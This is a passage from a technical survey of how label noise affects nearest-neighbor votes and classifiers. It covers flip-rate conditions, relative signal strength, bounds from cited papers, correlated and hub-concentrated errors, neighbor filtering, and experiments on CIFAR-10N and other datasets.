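No arrangement can do worse than the last one. Let q be the share of inputs at which a(x) exceeds 1/2, which is also the share the vote gets right. The labels are at most 100% correct on those inputs and at most 50% correct elsewhere, so their average accuracy a is at most q + (1 − q)/2. Rearranging gives q ≥ 2a − 1. If the errors are spread evenly and a is above 1/2, q is 1. So when a is above 1/2, the vote's accuracy can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to 1, which is 80% to 100% for labels that are 90% correct. When a is below 1/2, the vote's accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to just under 2a, so a vote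 on labels that are 40% correct could still be right almost 80% of the time.

With K classes, the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one, so perfect accuracy is possible when a exceeds 1/K. The lower end stays at 2a − 1, because the wrong labels at an input may all be the same class.

### When the best rule stays the same

If the classes overlap, even correct labels disagree with each other, and the share of correct ones no longer decides the matter. The vote now needs the most probable recorded label to be the most probable true label. Assume again that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, now at every input. The formula for the noisy regression function then becomes

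η̃(x) − 1/2 = (η(x) − 1/2) · (1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x)) · (1 − b(x)),

where

b(x) = (ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)) / ((2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x))).

The quantity b(x) measures how strongly the difference between the flip rates favors the less probable class. If b(x) is below 1, η̃ and η are on the same side of 1/2. By Theorem 1 of Cannings and colleagues, the best rule is the same for noisy and true labels if b(x) is below 1 at almost every input where η is not exactly 1/2. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3, b is 0.56 at η = 0.8, where the vote is right, and 1.67 at η = 0.6, where the vote is wrong.

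As η approaches 1/2, the denominator of b goes to zero, so the two flip rates must approach each other near the class boundary, unless no inputs lie there. Far from the boundary, the rates can differ a lot.

The second part of the theorem converts excess risk on noisy labels into excess risk on true labels. Suppose that ρ0(x) + ρ1(x) is never above 2ρ\* and b(x) never above b\*, with ρ\* below 1/2 and b\* below 1. Then any classifier satisfies

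true excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / ((1 − 2ρ\*)(1 − b\*)).

The constant comes from the formula for η̃. At every input, the noisy margin is at least (1 − 2ρ\*)(1 − b\*) times the true margin, and choosing the wrong label raises the probability of error by twice the margin. With ρ\* = 0.2 and b\* = 0.5, the constant is 1/0.3. If a classifier's error rate on the noisy labels is within one percentage point of the best possible, its error rate on the true labels is within 3.3 points of the Bayes classifier's.

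### Flip rates that vary but are equal for both classes

Some inputs, such as blurred photographs, may be hard to label whichever class they belong to. If both classes have the same flip rate f(x) at each input, b(x) is zero everywhere, and the best rule is unchanged as long as f(x) stays below 1/2. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved this for any distribution of inputs and true labels. They also showed that a classifier's excess risk on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρmax) times its excess risk on noisy labels, where ρmax is the highest flip rate.

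The result holds only for the ordinary error rate. If missing a 1 is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule predicts 1 wherever η exceeds t = 0.1. Menon and colleagues show that the matching cutoff for η̃ is t + f(x)(1 − 2t). This is 0.26 where f is 0.2 and 0.42 where f is 0.4, so applying the rule requires knowing f. The balanced-error rule, which needs no flip rates when they are constant within each class, has the same problem.

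Noise that varies from input to input can also change how inputs rank. An input with η = 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.4 has η̃ = 0.56, while one with η = 0.6 and perfect labels has η̃ = 0.60. The order stays the same if the flip rates are highest near the boundary and fall steadily on both sides of it, and if the difference between the two classes' rates meets a further condition. Some cutoff on the vote share, not necessarily 1/2, then recovers the Bayes classifier.

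The same paper tested this kind of noise on images of handwritten sixes and sevens. It left out the images closest to the boundary between the two classes and flipped the training labels of the rest more often the closer an image was to the boundary. The classifier fitted a linear score and a rising curve that turns the score into a probability. It classified 95.7% of test images correctly when 30% of the training labels were flipped, and 80.9% when 45% were flipped.

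### Noise that depends on how ambiguous the input is

Cannings and colleagues study a different kind of boundary noise, in which errors can make the vote more accurate. Near the boundary, they assume that

ρ0(x) = g(η(x)) and ρ1(x) = g(1 − η(x))

for some smooth function g. The chance of recording a true 0 as a 1 depends on how much the input looks like a 1, and the reverse error follows the same function. The doctor in their tumor example might make errors like this. At the boundary both rates equal g(1/2), so the difference between them vanishes there, as Theorem 1 requires.

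Very close to the boundary, the noisy margin is s times the true margin, where

s = 1 − 2g(1/2) + g′(1/2)

and g′ is the slope of g. Their expansion of the excess risk is the same as for symmetric noise, but with s in place of 1 − 2ρ. If the slope exceeds 2g(1/2), then s is above 1 and noisy labels are better for training than correct ones.

This is possible because the Bayes classifier predicts the most probable class, while almost half of the correct labels near the boundary are for the other class. Errors that replace the less common class with the more common one make the majority larger. Where η = 0.6, a labeler who always recorded the more probable class would mislabel 40% of the inputs, but a single neighbor with that label would be enough to make the best prediction.

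Their Example 2 takes g(1/2 + t) = g₀(1 + h₀t) for small t, which gives s = 1 + (h₀ − 2)g₀. The noise therefore helps if h₀ is above 2. The table sets g₀ = 0.2 and looks at students with η = 0.6, assuming that the formula still applies there. The last column compares excess risks in five dimensions, each with its best k:

| h₀ | Fails recorded as passes | Passes recorded as fails | All wrong records | η̃ | s | Labels needed, relative to correct labels | Excess risk, relative to correct labels |
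| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 16% | 24% | 20.8% | 0.52 | 0.2 | 25 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 0.56 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 19.2% | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 32% | 8% | 17.6% | 0.68 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

About a fifth of the records are wrong in every row, but the number of labels needed varies 80-fold. The benefit in the last row depends on the inputs the labeler finds ambiguous being centered on the true boundary. If they are centered elsewhere, the same tendency to favor the class that looks likelier produces a disagreement region.

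### Relative signal strength

The factors 1 − 2ρ and s both compare a noisy margin with a true one. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this ratio into a general measure, the relative signal strength. For two classes it is

M(x) = max{ (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2), 0 }.

It is zero in the disagreement region and above 1 where noise makes the majority clearer. It is infinite by definition where η is exactly 1/2, because both predictions are equally good there.

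With more classes, M(x) is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

(lead of the top noisy class over j) / (lead of the top true class over j),

where a lead is a difference in probability and 0/0 counts as infinity. For example, suppose that the true class is certainly the second of three and the recorded labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second class leads the first by 0.3 instead of 1 and the third by 0.5 instead of 1, so M is 0.3.

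A labeler whose probabilities are closer to the true ones overall can have a weaker signal. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, one labeler might record 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and another 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The first labeler is closer by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its M is 0.67, while the second labeler's is 0.69.

### From noisy excess risk to true excess risk

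Zhu and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any κ > 0,

true excess risk ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (noisy excess risk)/κ.

This bound is called an oracle inequality. Where M exceeds κ, a wrong choice raises the error rate on true labels by at most 1/κ times as much as it raises the error rate on noisy ones. Everywhere else, the bound counts a full error. Since κ is free, one can pick the value that gives the smallest bound.

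The oracle inequality removes a weakness of the bound with ρmax. Suppose both classes have a flip rate of 10% at 99% of inputs and 49.9% at the rest. Then 1/(1 − 2ρmax) is 500, so a noisy excess risk of one percentage point gives a bound of 500 points, which is uninformative. With κ just below 0.8, the oracle inequality gives a bound of about 2.25 points, of which 1 comes from the inputs with the higher flip rate and 1.25 from dividing the noisy excess risk by κ.

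If a neighbor vote meets Stone's conditions on k, its noisy excess risk goes to zero, so the second term vanishes for every fixed κ. Since κ can be arbitrarily small, the true excess risk in the limit is at most the probability that M = 0. M is zero in the disagreement region and at any inputs where only the noisy labels are tied. If there are no such ties, the true excess risk converges to the average of |2η(X) − 1| over all inputs, with zero counted outside the disagreement region.

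Convergence can be slow if many inputs have a weak signal. Suppose that P(M(X) ≤ κ) is at most ε + Cκ^α and the noisy excess risk falls like n^(−r). With the best κ, the true excess risk is then at most ε plus a term of order n^(−rα/(1+α)), which is n^(−r/2) when α = 1. The rate r depends on how smooth η̃ is, and η̃ can be much less smooth than η. If the flip rate jumps between two adjacent regions, η̃ also jumps, and neighbors from across the boundary bias the vote even if η is constant.

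### A floor for every method

A cleverer method cannot avoid the first term in general. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems with K classes in which M exceeds κ at all but a share ε of the inputs. For every learner that sees only noisy labels, at least one of these problems has an expected excess risk of at least

(1 − 1/K)ε + a term of order 1/(κ√n).

The proof puts a share ε of the inputs at a single point x₀, where the labeler always records class 1. The true class at x₀ is fixed but could be any of the K classes, and the data would look the same in each case. If the true class is chosen uniformly at random, any prediction at x₀ is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The average loss over the K cases is therefore (1 − 1/K)ε, so the loss is at least that large in one of them. At the other points, the recorded labels are random and favor the right class only slightly, so a sample of size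 n often favors the wrong one. These mistakes add an error of order 1/√n on noisy labels and about 1/κ times that on true labels, which gives the second term.

Picking the classifier that best fits the noisy labels comes close to this floor. Its excess risk is at most ε plus a term of order 1/(κ√n), up to logarithms, if the classifier family has limited complexity and contains the best rule for the noisy labels. The gap of ε/K remains because a learner that knew where the signal was missing could guess at random there.

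Moving the cutoff can still help when one class has more errors than the other. That correction makes an extra assumption, that flip rates are constant within each class, and uses it to work out the right answers in the disagreement region. Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal only for a learner without that knowledge.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a coarser measure. If ρ0(x) + ρ1(x) is at most ρ everywhere, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels has an excess risk, relative to the best classifier in its family, of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes with more data. No method can guarantee less than ρ/16. With ρ = 0.2, these bounds are 60 and 1.25 percentage points. Symmetric noise with a 10% flip rate also has ρ = 0.2 but causes no lasting excess risk. Unlike relative signal strength,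 ρ does not capture this difference. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) extends excess-risk bounds to deep networks trained on examples that depend on one another, and splits the error into a statistical part and an approximation part.

### Noise that leaves every best rule unchanged

Zhu and colleagues show that if the true classes do not overlap, label noise leaves the best classification rule unchanged exactly when, at every input, each true class is more likely to be recorded correctly than to be recorded as any other particular class.

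If nothing is known about the overlap, the condition is much stricter. The best rule is unchanged for every possible distribution exactly when the matrix at each x has the form

1/K + e(x) on the diagonal and 1/K − e(x)/(K − 1) elsewhere, with e(x) > 0.

This is symmetric noise whose level may vary from input to input. Any other matrix affects some classes differently from others, and where two classes are almost equally probable, a slight asymmetry can reverse their order. For two classes, the condition reduces to equal flip rates below 1/2, the case that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan studied.

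### How much signal human labels contain

Human errors are unlikely to satisfy the strict condition, but they may come close enough. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 with three human labels per image. In its noisiest label set, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the region without signal covers at most 4% of the inputs.

The estimate of M for each test image comes from two linear classifiers trained on DINOv2 representations, one with the correct labels and one with the noisy labels. Their predicted probabilities serve as estimates of the true and noisy class probabilities. The estimate of M is zero wherever the two classifiers predict different classes, so the 4% figure is essentially the rate at which they disagree.

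The figure is only as accurate as those models' probabilities. A linear classifier separates any two classes with a flat boundary. A small group of similar images that annotators consistently mislabel would hardly move this boundary, so the estimate could miss errors that a neighbor vote would reproduce. The method also requires correct labels for the training set, which most noisy datasets lack.

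Results on the same labels suggest that the region is small. The linear classifier trained on the noisy labels was right on 95.7% of test images, and the linear layer that Di Salvo and colleagues trained with a loss function for noisy labels was right on 98.3%. The region without signal must therefore be closer to 2% than to 4%, unless that loss function recovered the right class where most of the labels were wrong.

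Ignoring the noise also worked well on the other human labels. The same linear classifier on a pretrained representation beat the leading published methods on four less noisy label sets for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best of those methods. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, one published method did slightly better, with 96.3%.

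### Why more noisy labels cannot locate the disagreement region

Unlimited noisy data would determine η̃ but not η. Zhu and colleagues point out that any η̃ can arise from any η. This happens if the labeler ignores the truth and records a 1 with probability η̃(x). The label can therefore be wrong even when the vote is unanimous.

Milder noise leaves the same ambiguity. Im and Grigas construct two situations with three possible inputs, A, B and C. The true label is always 1 at A and always 0 at C, so there are clear-cut inputs of both classes. With ρ = 0.4, the situations differ only at B:

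| At input B | First situation | Second situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| η | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| True 1s recorded as 0 | 20% | 0% |
| True 0s recorded as 1 | 0% | 20% |
| η̃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best prediction | 1 | 0 |

If the flip rates were constant within each class, we could estimate them from the labels at A and C and then determine the class at B. Here the rates at B are separate unknowns, so no amount of data from A and C helps. Any learner picks the wrong class at B at least half the time in one of the two situations.

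A cap on the flip rates would narrow where the problem can occur. If neither rate exceeds r at any input, then η̃ is at most (1 + r)/2 wherever η is at most 1/2. A limiting vote share above (1 + r)/2 therefore proves that class 1 is the better prediction, and a share below (1 − r)/2 proves the same for class 0. With r = 0.3, only inputs with vote shares between 35% and 65% remain in doubt. But the cap has to come from a source other than the noisy labels, since they are compatible with any flip rates.

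### What trusted labels add

A few dozen verified labels can be enough to identify the right class at an input where even unlimited noisy labels are not. At input B, the majority vote of 41 verified labels gives the right class about 95% of the time.

Fewer labels need to be verified if the checks are limited to inputs where the candidate classifiers give different predictions. Suppose the office with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3 wants to know whether a cutoff of 0.4 on the vote share is better than 0.5. If it chose students at random, it would need to check about 300 results to pick the better cutoff with 95% probability. The two cutoffs give different predictions only for students who study between 10 and 20 hours, so about 75 checks in that range are enough.

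When flip rates vary, verified labels from one region say little about another. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, combine a large noisy dataset with a small audited one that contains both the true and the recorded label of each example. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate η̃(x) from the noisy data and the flip rates ρ0(x) and ρ1(x) from the audited data.
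2. Compare η̃(x) with the local cutoff (1 + ρ0(x) − ρ1(x))/2. If the difference exceeds a safety margin, replace the recorded label with the class that the comparison indicates.
3. For the remaining examples, either ask an expert or draw a new label at random in each round of training, using the estimated probability of each class.

The safety margin has to cover the estimation errors, which depend mainly on the audit if the noisy dataset is large. If the flip rates are constant within each class, the audit's contribution to the squared error shrinks like 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of audited examples. If the flip rates vary with x, we have to estimate two whole functions from the audit. When these functions have limited slope and x has ten dimensions, the standard rate for the squared error is only about n₀^(−1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 audited examples then reduce this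 error by a factor of about 3, compared with 1,000 for constant flip rates.

The method also requires ρ0(x) + ρ1(x) to be below 1. At a point like x₀ in the lower bound, where the labeler records the same class regardless of the true class, the sum is 1. The recorded labels there contain no information about the true class, and only verified labels can supply it.

Where the best rule is unchanged but the signal fades near the boundary, noisy labels still have a calculable value. Suppose both classes have the flip rate 1/2 − |η(x) − 1/2|, which reaches 1/2 exactly at the boundary. The noisy margin is then twice the square of the true margin. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, analyze cases in which the noisy margin is at least a constant times the true margin to the power γ. In d dimensions, with Hölder exponent β for η, n noisy labels are worth about

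n^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d))

true labels. With γ = 2, β = 1 and d = 2, a million noisy labels are worth about 10,000 true ones, up to a constant. Under symmetric noise γ is 1, so only a constant factor is lost. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, give a nearest-neighbor classifier that attains the best possible rate, up to a logarithm, when both regression functions are smooth.

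*Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to noisy data that may point to the wrong class. It adds an "ambiguity level", which measures the possible loss near the boundary from inputs where the noisy labels lack a strong signal. The higher this level, the more the classifier must rely on the trusted labels.

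## What happens when wrong labels lie close together?

The guarantees so far assume that once the inputs are fixed, each recorded label is right or wrong independently of the others. Real errors often break this assumption. Suppose the office sorts its forms by hours of study before a clerk types them in, and the clerk now and then misreads a whole stack. Students with similar hours then tend to have wrong records together, and the classifier counts their labels in the same vote.

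### What correlated votes are worth

Let v be the variance of a single vote and r the correlation between any two of the k votes. The variance of their average is a sum of k terms of size v and k(k − 1) terms of size rv, divided by k². This comes to

(v/k)·(1 + (k − 1)r),

whereas independent votes would give v/k. Measured by variance, k correlated votes therefore carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

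independent ones. With r = 0.1, 50 votes are worth 50/5.9, or about 8.5. As k grows, the value approaches 1/r, so no number of such votes is worth more than 10 independent ones.

The effect on accuracy is large even for a correlation this weak. Take again a neighborhood in which every true label is the same and the flip rate is 0.3. These are the chances of a wrong majority:

| Voters | 5 | 51 | 101 | Unlimited |
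| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors | 0.16 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0 |
| Errors with correlation 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The second row assumes that each neighborhood's flip rate is drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.145, which produces a correlation of 0.1. The flip rate is above 1/2 in a tenth of the neighborhoods, so the chance of a wrong majority levels off at 0.10.

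Whether more data helps depends on whether the groups of linked errors grow with the dataset. If labels go wrong in groups of five, 50 votes count as 10 independent votes and 500 count as 100, so the vote is still consistent if the groups stay at five as the dataset grows. But if the clerk misjudges everyone in some range of hours, more data doesn't help there, because each new student in that range also gets a wrong record.

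### Scattered and concentrated errors

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, a paper they revised in 2020, compare the two extremes. For scattered errors they derive the chance that the right label wins. Let q_j be the probability that a neighbor's recorded label is class j, and let class 1 be correct. If the k votes are independent, the right label wins with probability

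Q = Σ (k! / (n₁!·n₂!·…·n_K!)) · q₁^n₁ · q₂^n₂ · … · q_K^n_K,

where the sum runs over all ways of dividing k votes among K classes such that n₁ is larger than every other count. A tie counts as a loss. The label only needs a plurality, meaning more votes than any other label, and not a majority.

In a small example with five voters, ten classes and a neighborhood with one true class, 40% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels name the same class, the right label needs at least three votes to win, and Q is 0.68. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the right label can also win with two votes if the other three go to different classes. This raises Q by 0.16, to 0.84.

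To apply the formula to real data, Drory and colleagues took the correct labels around each test example, calculated how the noise would change their proportions, and used the result as q. They measured distances between raw pixels for MNIST, and between the internal features of neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The predicted accuracies closely matched those of actual neighbor votes for several values of k.

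They then concentrated the errors within each class by grouping the training images into clusters by their features and giving every image in one cluster the same wrong label. One of their examples of such errors is an annotator who marks every poodle as a cat. With ten clusters per class, about 10% of the labels were wrong, and with two, about 50%. As with the spam filter that mislabels every message of certain kinds, the vote's accuracy should then be about 1 minus the share of wrong labels.

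Convolutional networks trained on these labels behaved the same way. With 20% of the MNIST labels noisy, a network still reached nearly 100% accuracy on test images when the noisy labels were scattered at random, but only about 80% when they were concentrated. The network's output probabilities for a test image also roughly matched the mix of recorded labels near that image, which suggests that these networks were averaging over local examples much as a vote does. The formula predicted the networks' accuracy less exactly than the votes'.

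### Errors at points that many queries share

Wrong labels that aren't close together can also do unusual damage if they belong to examples that are neighbors of many queries. In high-dimensional data, some examples, known as hubs, appear in very many neighbor lists, while many others appear in none. Stone's proof limits how many lists one point can appear in, but this limit grows exponentially with the dimension, so it allows very large hubs.

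In *Hubness-aware kNN Classification of High-dimensional Data in Presence of Label Noise* (2015), Tomašev and Buza ran experiments in which an example's chance of getting a wrong label was proportional to the number of nearest-neighbor lists it appears in. This makes the share of wrong votes larger than the share of wrong labels, by a factor of about 1 + (s/k)² when few labels are wrong, where k is the mean number of lists per example and s is the standard deviation. If s = k, mislabeling 5% of the examples makes about 10% of the votes wrong.

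They tested this on subsets of ImageNet with k = 5 and hand-designed image features of the kind common before learned representations. The right-hand column shows a modified vote, in which each neighbor votes for the classes of the training examples that have it as a neighbor, instead of its own label.

| Training labels | Ordinary vote | Modified vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 79.8% | 81.4% |
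| 30% wrong, at random | 70.5% | 79.6% |
| 30% wrong, mostly at hubs | 43.8% | 79.2% |

The modified vote loses little accuracy because a hub has many such examples, and their labels outvote its own. Raising k to 20 helped the ordinary vote much less when the errors were at hubs than when they were random.

A few examples are enough to cause this kind of failure. In an earlier dataset of 2,731 images, a file error had turned five images into vectors of zeros. In 1,000 dimensions, these became the nearest neighbors of so many other images that the accuracy of a five-neighbor vote fell to 21.2%, worse than always guessing the largest class. The fault was in the inputs rather than the labels, but a few mislabeled examples can affect many predictions in the same way.

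An attacker can find hubs without access to the neighbor lists. In a collection of 5,574 text messages, hubs tended to be those with the lowest total word-pattern weight, which are mostly short. When Tomašev and Buza flipped the labels of the lowest-weight messages, the neighbors' labels disagreed with the correct ones even more often than when they targeted hubs directly.

### A guarantee for errors that keep their distance

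*Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) proves a guarantee without assuming anything about how errors arise. The training data are n examples with ordinary labels, plus a set of corrupted examples that can lie anywhere and carry any labels. The guarantee depends on the corrupted set only through S, the smallest distance between any two of its points.

The theorem assumes Hölder smoothness with exponent β, a density of at least p₀ wherever inputs occur, and an input region that is nowhere too thin. For a chosen margin Δ and failure probability δ, it requires

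k ≥ K_l · log²(1/δ) · (log n)/Δ² and k ≤ K_u · min{S^d, Δ^(d/β)} · n,

where K_l and K_u are constants that depend on the distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every input with a margin of at least Δ: a label agrees with the vote if and only if it is the Bayes label, the most probable true label there.

The lower bound on k controls chance errors. In the upper bound, Δ^(d/β) controls the distance error and S^d limits the influence of the corrupted examples. *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (Shubham, Karjol and colleagues, 2026) gives the constant as K_u = ω·v_d·p₀, where v_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and ω is the smallest fraction of any small ball around an input that lies inside the input region. A ball of radius S around a query then contains at least K_u·S^d·n ordinary examples on average. If k is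 below this number, the voters come from within a distance of about S, and few corrupted examples fit there. In the plane, for example, a disk of radius S has room for at most seven points that are all at least S apart, and seven bad votes have little effect among several thousand.

If k also satisfies a somewhat different lower bound, the excess risk falls at the same rate as with correct labels, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how maliciously someone chose the corrupted examples' labels.

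### Why a fixed share of errors is not covered

The condition on S is much more restrictive than it looks. Suppose there are m corrupted examples in an input region of volume V. Balls of radius S/2 around them cannot overlap, and each covers a volume of at least ω·v_d·(S/2)^d inside the region. Together they cannot exceed V, so

S^d ≤ 2^d·V / (ω·v_d·m).

S^d is therefore at most a constant divided by the number of corrupted examples. Inserting this into the upper bound on k, and using the fact that p₀V is at most 1, gives

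k ≤ 2^d · n/m.

If a fixed share of the examples is corrupted, n/m is constant, so this upper limit on k doesn't change as the dataset grows, while the lower bound rises with log n. Once the dataset is large enough, no k satisfies both bounds and the theorem no longer applies.

If one example in five is corrupted, then n/m = 4, and in the plane k can be at most 16. But with a million examples and a margin of 0.1, k must be at least about 1,400, even before the lower bound's constants are included. For a fixed margin, the number of corrupted examples can grow at most like n/log n. To reach the best rate of convergence in the plane with β = 1, k must grow like √n, so m can also be at most a constant multiple of √n.

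In higher dimensions the limit of 2^d·n/m is looser, but k can come near it only when the errors are spaced as evenly as possible. Randomly placed errors force k to be much smaller, because S depends only on the closest pair. Among m random points there are about m²/2 pairs, and each pair lies within a distance s with probability about v_d·s^d. The closest pair therefore has v_d·S^d near 2/m², which limits k to at most about 2n/m². With a million examples, that limit is about 200 for 100 random errors and about two for 1,000.

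The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since 1,000 random errors in a million labels would not be a problem for a vote. Symmetric noise at a rate of 20% violates the condition badly, yet the vote is still consistent because the errors are independent. Bahri and colleagues list as open problems how to better measure the harm an arrangement of errors does and how to prove matching lower bounds.

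Counting the altered labels among the k voters gives a weaker guarantee that does cover a fixed share of wrong labels. If j of the voters have altered labels, the share of 1-votes moves by at most j/k, so the vote is right wherever the margin exceeds the chance error plus the distance error plus j/k. If 20% of the labels in every neighborhood are wrong, the vote is right in the limit wherever the margin is above 0.2, even if every error favors the less probable class. The guarantee depends on how many errors fall in the same neighborhood, which the distance between the two closest errors measures only crudely.

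Bahri and colleagues also used a simulation to test the role of S. They drew 100 correctly labeled points from two overlapping clouds in the plane and added 100 mislabeled points on a square grid. With 10 voters, accuracy rose as they widened the grid, and the vote reached 90% with fewer correct examples. But a wider grid also puts fewer mislabeled points near any given query, so the result supports the local count at least as much as it supports S.

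### The vote flags unusual labels as well as wrong ones

The theorem suggests cleaning a dataset by removing every label that disagrees with the vote of its neighbors. The idea goes back to a 1972 paper by Dennis Wilson, who used three neighbors. But the theorem compares a label with the most probable label at that input, not with the true label, and the two can differ wherever the classes overlap. For example, 40% of the students who study 15 hours fail, and a reliable vote flags all of those fails even if the office recorded them correctly.

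For students spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours, a perfect vote flags 30.6% of the records even when none is wrong. If the office flips 20% of the records at random, the vote flags 38.4% of all records, and nearly two thirds of those flagged are correct. It also misses 30.6% of the wrong records. The missed records belong to students who had an unexpected result, such as a fail after 30 hours of study, that the office changed to the expected one.

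Removing the flagged labels is still useful for training a classifier, because the remaining labels all match the best prediction. But removing them would ruin an estimate of η, because the remaining students would appear certain to pass or certain to fail. A human checker would probably leave most of the flagged labels unchanged. The problem is small when classes hardly overlap, as with handwritten digits.

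### Filtering in practice

Bahri and colleagues tried the filter on neural networks of the time. They trained a preliminary network and used its last layer to measure distances between training examples. They then removed each example whose label differed from the most common label among its 500 nearest neighbors (50 on small datasets), and trained a new network on the rest. In most experiments, a small share of the labels was known to be correct. They trained the preliminary network on either those labels alone or all the labels, whichever gave better accuracy on held-out trusted examples.

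They varied the noise rate from 0 to 100% in eleven steps and measured the area under the curve of test error against noise rate, so lower numbers are better. The table shows results for uniform noise with 5% trusted labels. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Fashion MNIST is a set of clothing images. Loss correction is a 2018 method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that uses the trusted labels to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others.

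| Dataset | All labels, no filter | Trusted labels only | Loss correction | Neighbor filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fashion MNIST | 2.54 | 1.88 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| SVHN | 4.95 | 3.52 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 7.00 | 5.43 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.29 | 10.22 | 9.59 | 9.57 |

Among methods that train a new network, the filter performed best in 27 of 33 comparisons across datasets and shares of trusted labels. It did not help on CIFAR-100, where the last layer has 100 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues suspect that neighbors are less informative in that higher-dimensional space.

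The filter did worse on a third kind of noise, meant to imitate confusion between similar classes. Each label selected for corruption had a 50% chance of changing to one particular other class and otherwise stayed the same. The filter still beat its competitors on the smaller datasets, but it did worse than the best of them on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on SVHN. Bahri and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the noise, which makes it harder for a majority of neighbors to filter out.

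The arithmetic of voting explains only part of this. At a noise rate of 80%, in a neighborhood with one true class, 60% of the labels are right and 40% are from a single wrong class. Among 500 neighbors, the right label leads by 100 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 22, so it should almost always win. Two other explanations seem more likely. A network trained on such labels may learn to place the two classes close together, so that their neighborhoods mix. Loss correction also has an advantage, because the noise has exactly the form it estimates.

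All these experiments also flipped each label independently of the others. Even the confusion noise spread its errors evenly over each class, so the results do not show how well the filter works when errors cluster.

The filter fails when wrong labels are clustered, a case that the usual analysis of filtering leaves out. Shubham and colleagues calculate how many errors survive by assuming that the recorded label and the neighbors' vote are independent given the true label. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the vote is right 80% of the time. Under independence, the vote is wrong for only 20% of the mislabeled examples, so filtering leaves a set in which 5.9% of the labels are wrong. If the 20% are wrong because whole clusters carry the wrong label, the vote is still right 80% of the time, but it is wrong at exactly the mislabeled examples.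 The filter then removes nothing, and 20% of the labels are still wrong.

### High dimension and better representations

Shubham and colleagues also examine the theorem in high dimension. The volume v_d in the constant K_u shrinks faster than exponentially as d grows. It is 3.1 in two dimensions, 0.026 in twenty and about 10⁻⁴⁰ in a hundred. So for fixed n and S, the upper bound on k eventually falls below the lower bound, leaving no valid k. But S need not stay fixed, which weakens the argument. Typical distances in a unit cube grow like √d, which offsets much of the decline. The guarantee can vanish in high dimension, but that does not mean the vote must fail.

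Their remedy is to measure distances in a representation that ignores irrelevant variation. In one simulation, the true label depended only on the length of the input vector, and 45% of the labels were wrong. They kept the 40% of examples whose labels agreed with their neighbors' labels by the largest margin over chance. In 200 dimensions, about 74% of the kept labels were correct, whether they found neighbors using the full vectors or only the lengths. In 1,000 dimensions, 55% were correct using the full vectors, no better than a random selection, but 75% were correct using the lengths, which reduce the problem to one dimension.

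The useful invariances of real images are not known in advance. Shubham and colleagues therefore also learned a representation by contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered versions of the same image similar vectors and needs no labels. They applied it to the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N:

| Training set | Correct labels in it | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
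| All images, correct labels | 100% | 82.6% |
| All images, human labels | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| Random 40% | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| 40% chosen by neighbors in pixel space | 77.3% | 51.4% |
| 40% chosen by neighbors in the learned representation | 90.5% | 65.3% |

Human errors on these images are therefore scattered enough that comparing each label with its neighbors' labels finds most of them. The 9.5% that remain agreed with their neighbors, either because people mislabeled similar images in the same way or because the representation put the wrong images together. Selecting images by pixels gave cleaner labels than a random 40% but a worse classifier, presumably because images whose pixel neighbors agree are not typical of the whole set.

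A learned representation can make the chosen labels less accurate. On rotated handwritten digits with 40% random label errors, 99.7% of the labels chosen in pixel space were correct, compared with 78.2% in a contrastive representation and 99.8% in a representation designed to be unaffected by rotation.

### The worst case

Diochnos distinguishes noise processes from poisoning attacks, in which someone deliberately alters the training data. An attacker who knows the query can put all the errors among the query's neighbors, so the prediction's robustness depends on how many votes must change to reverse it.

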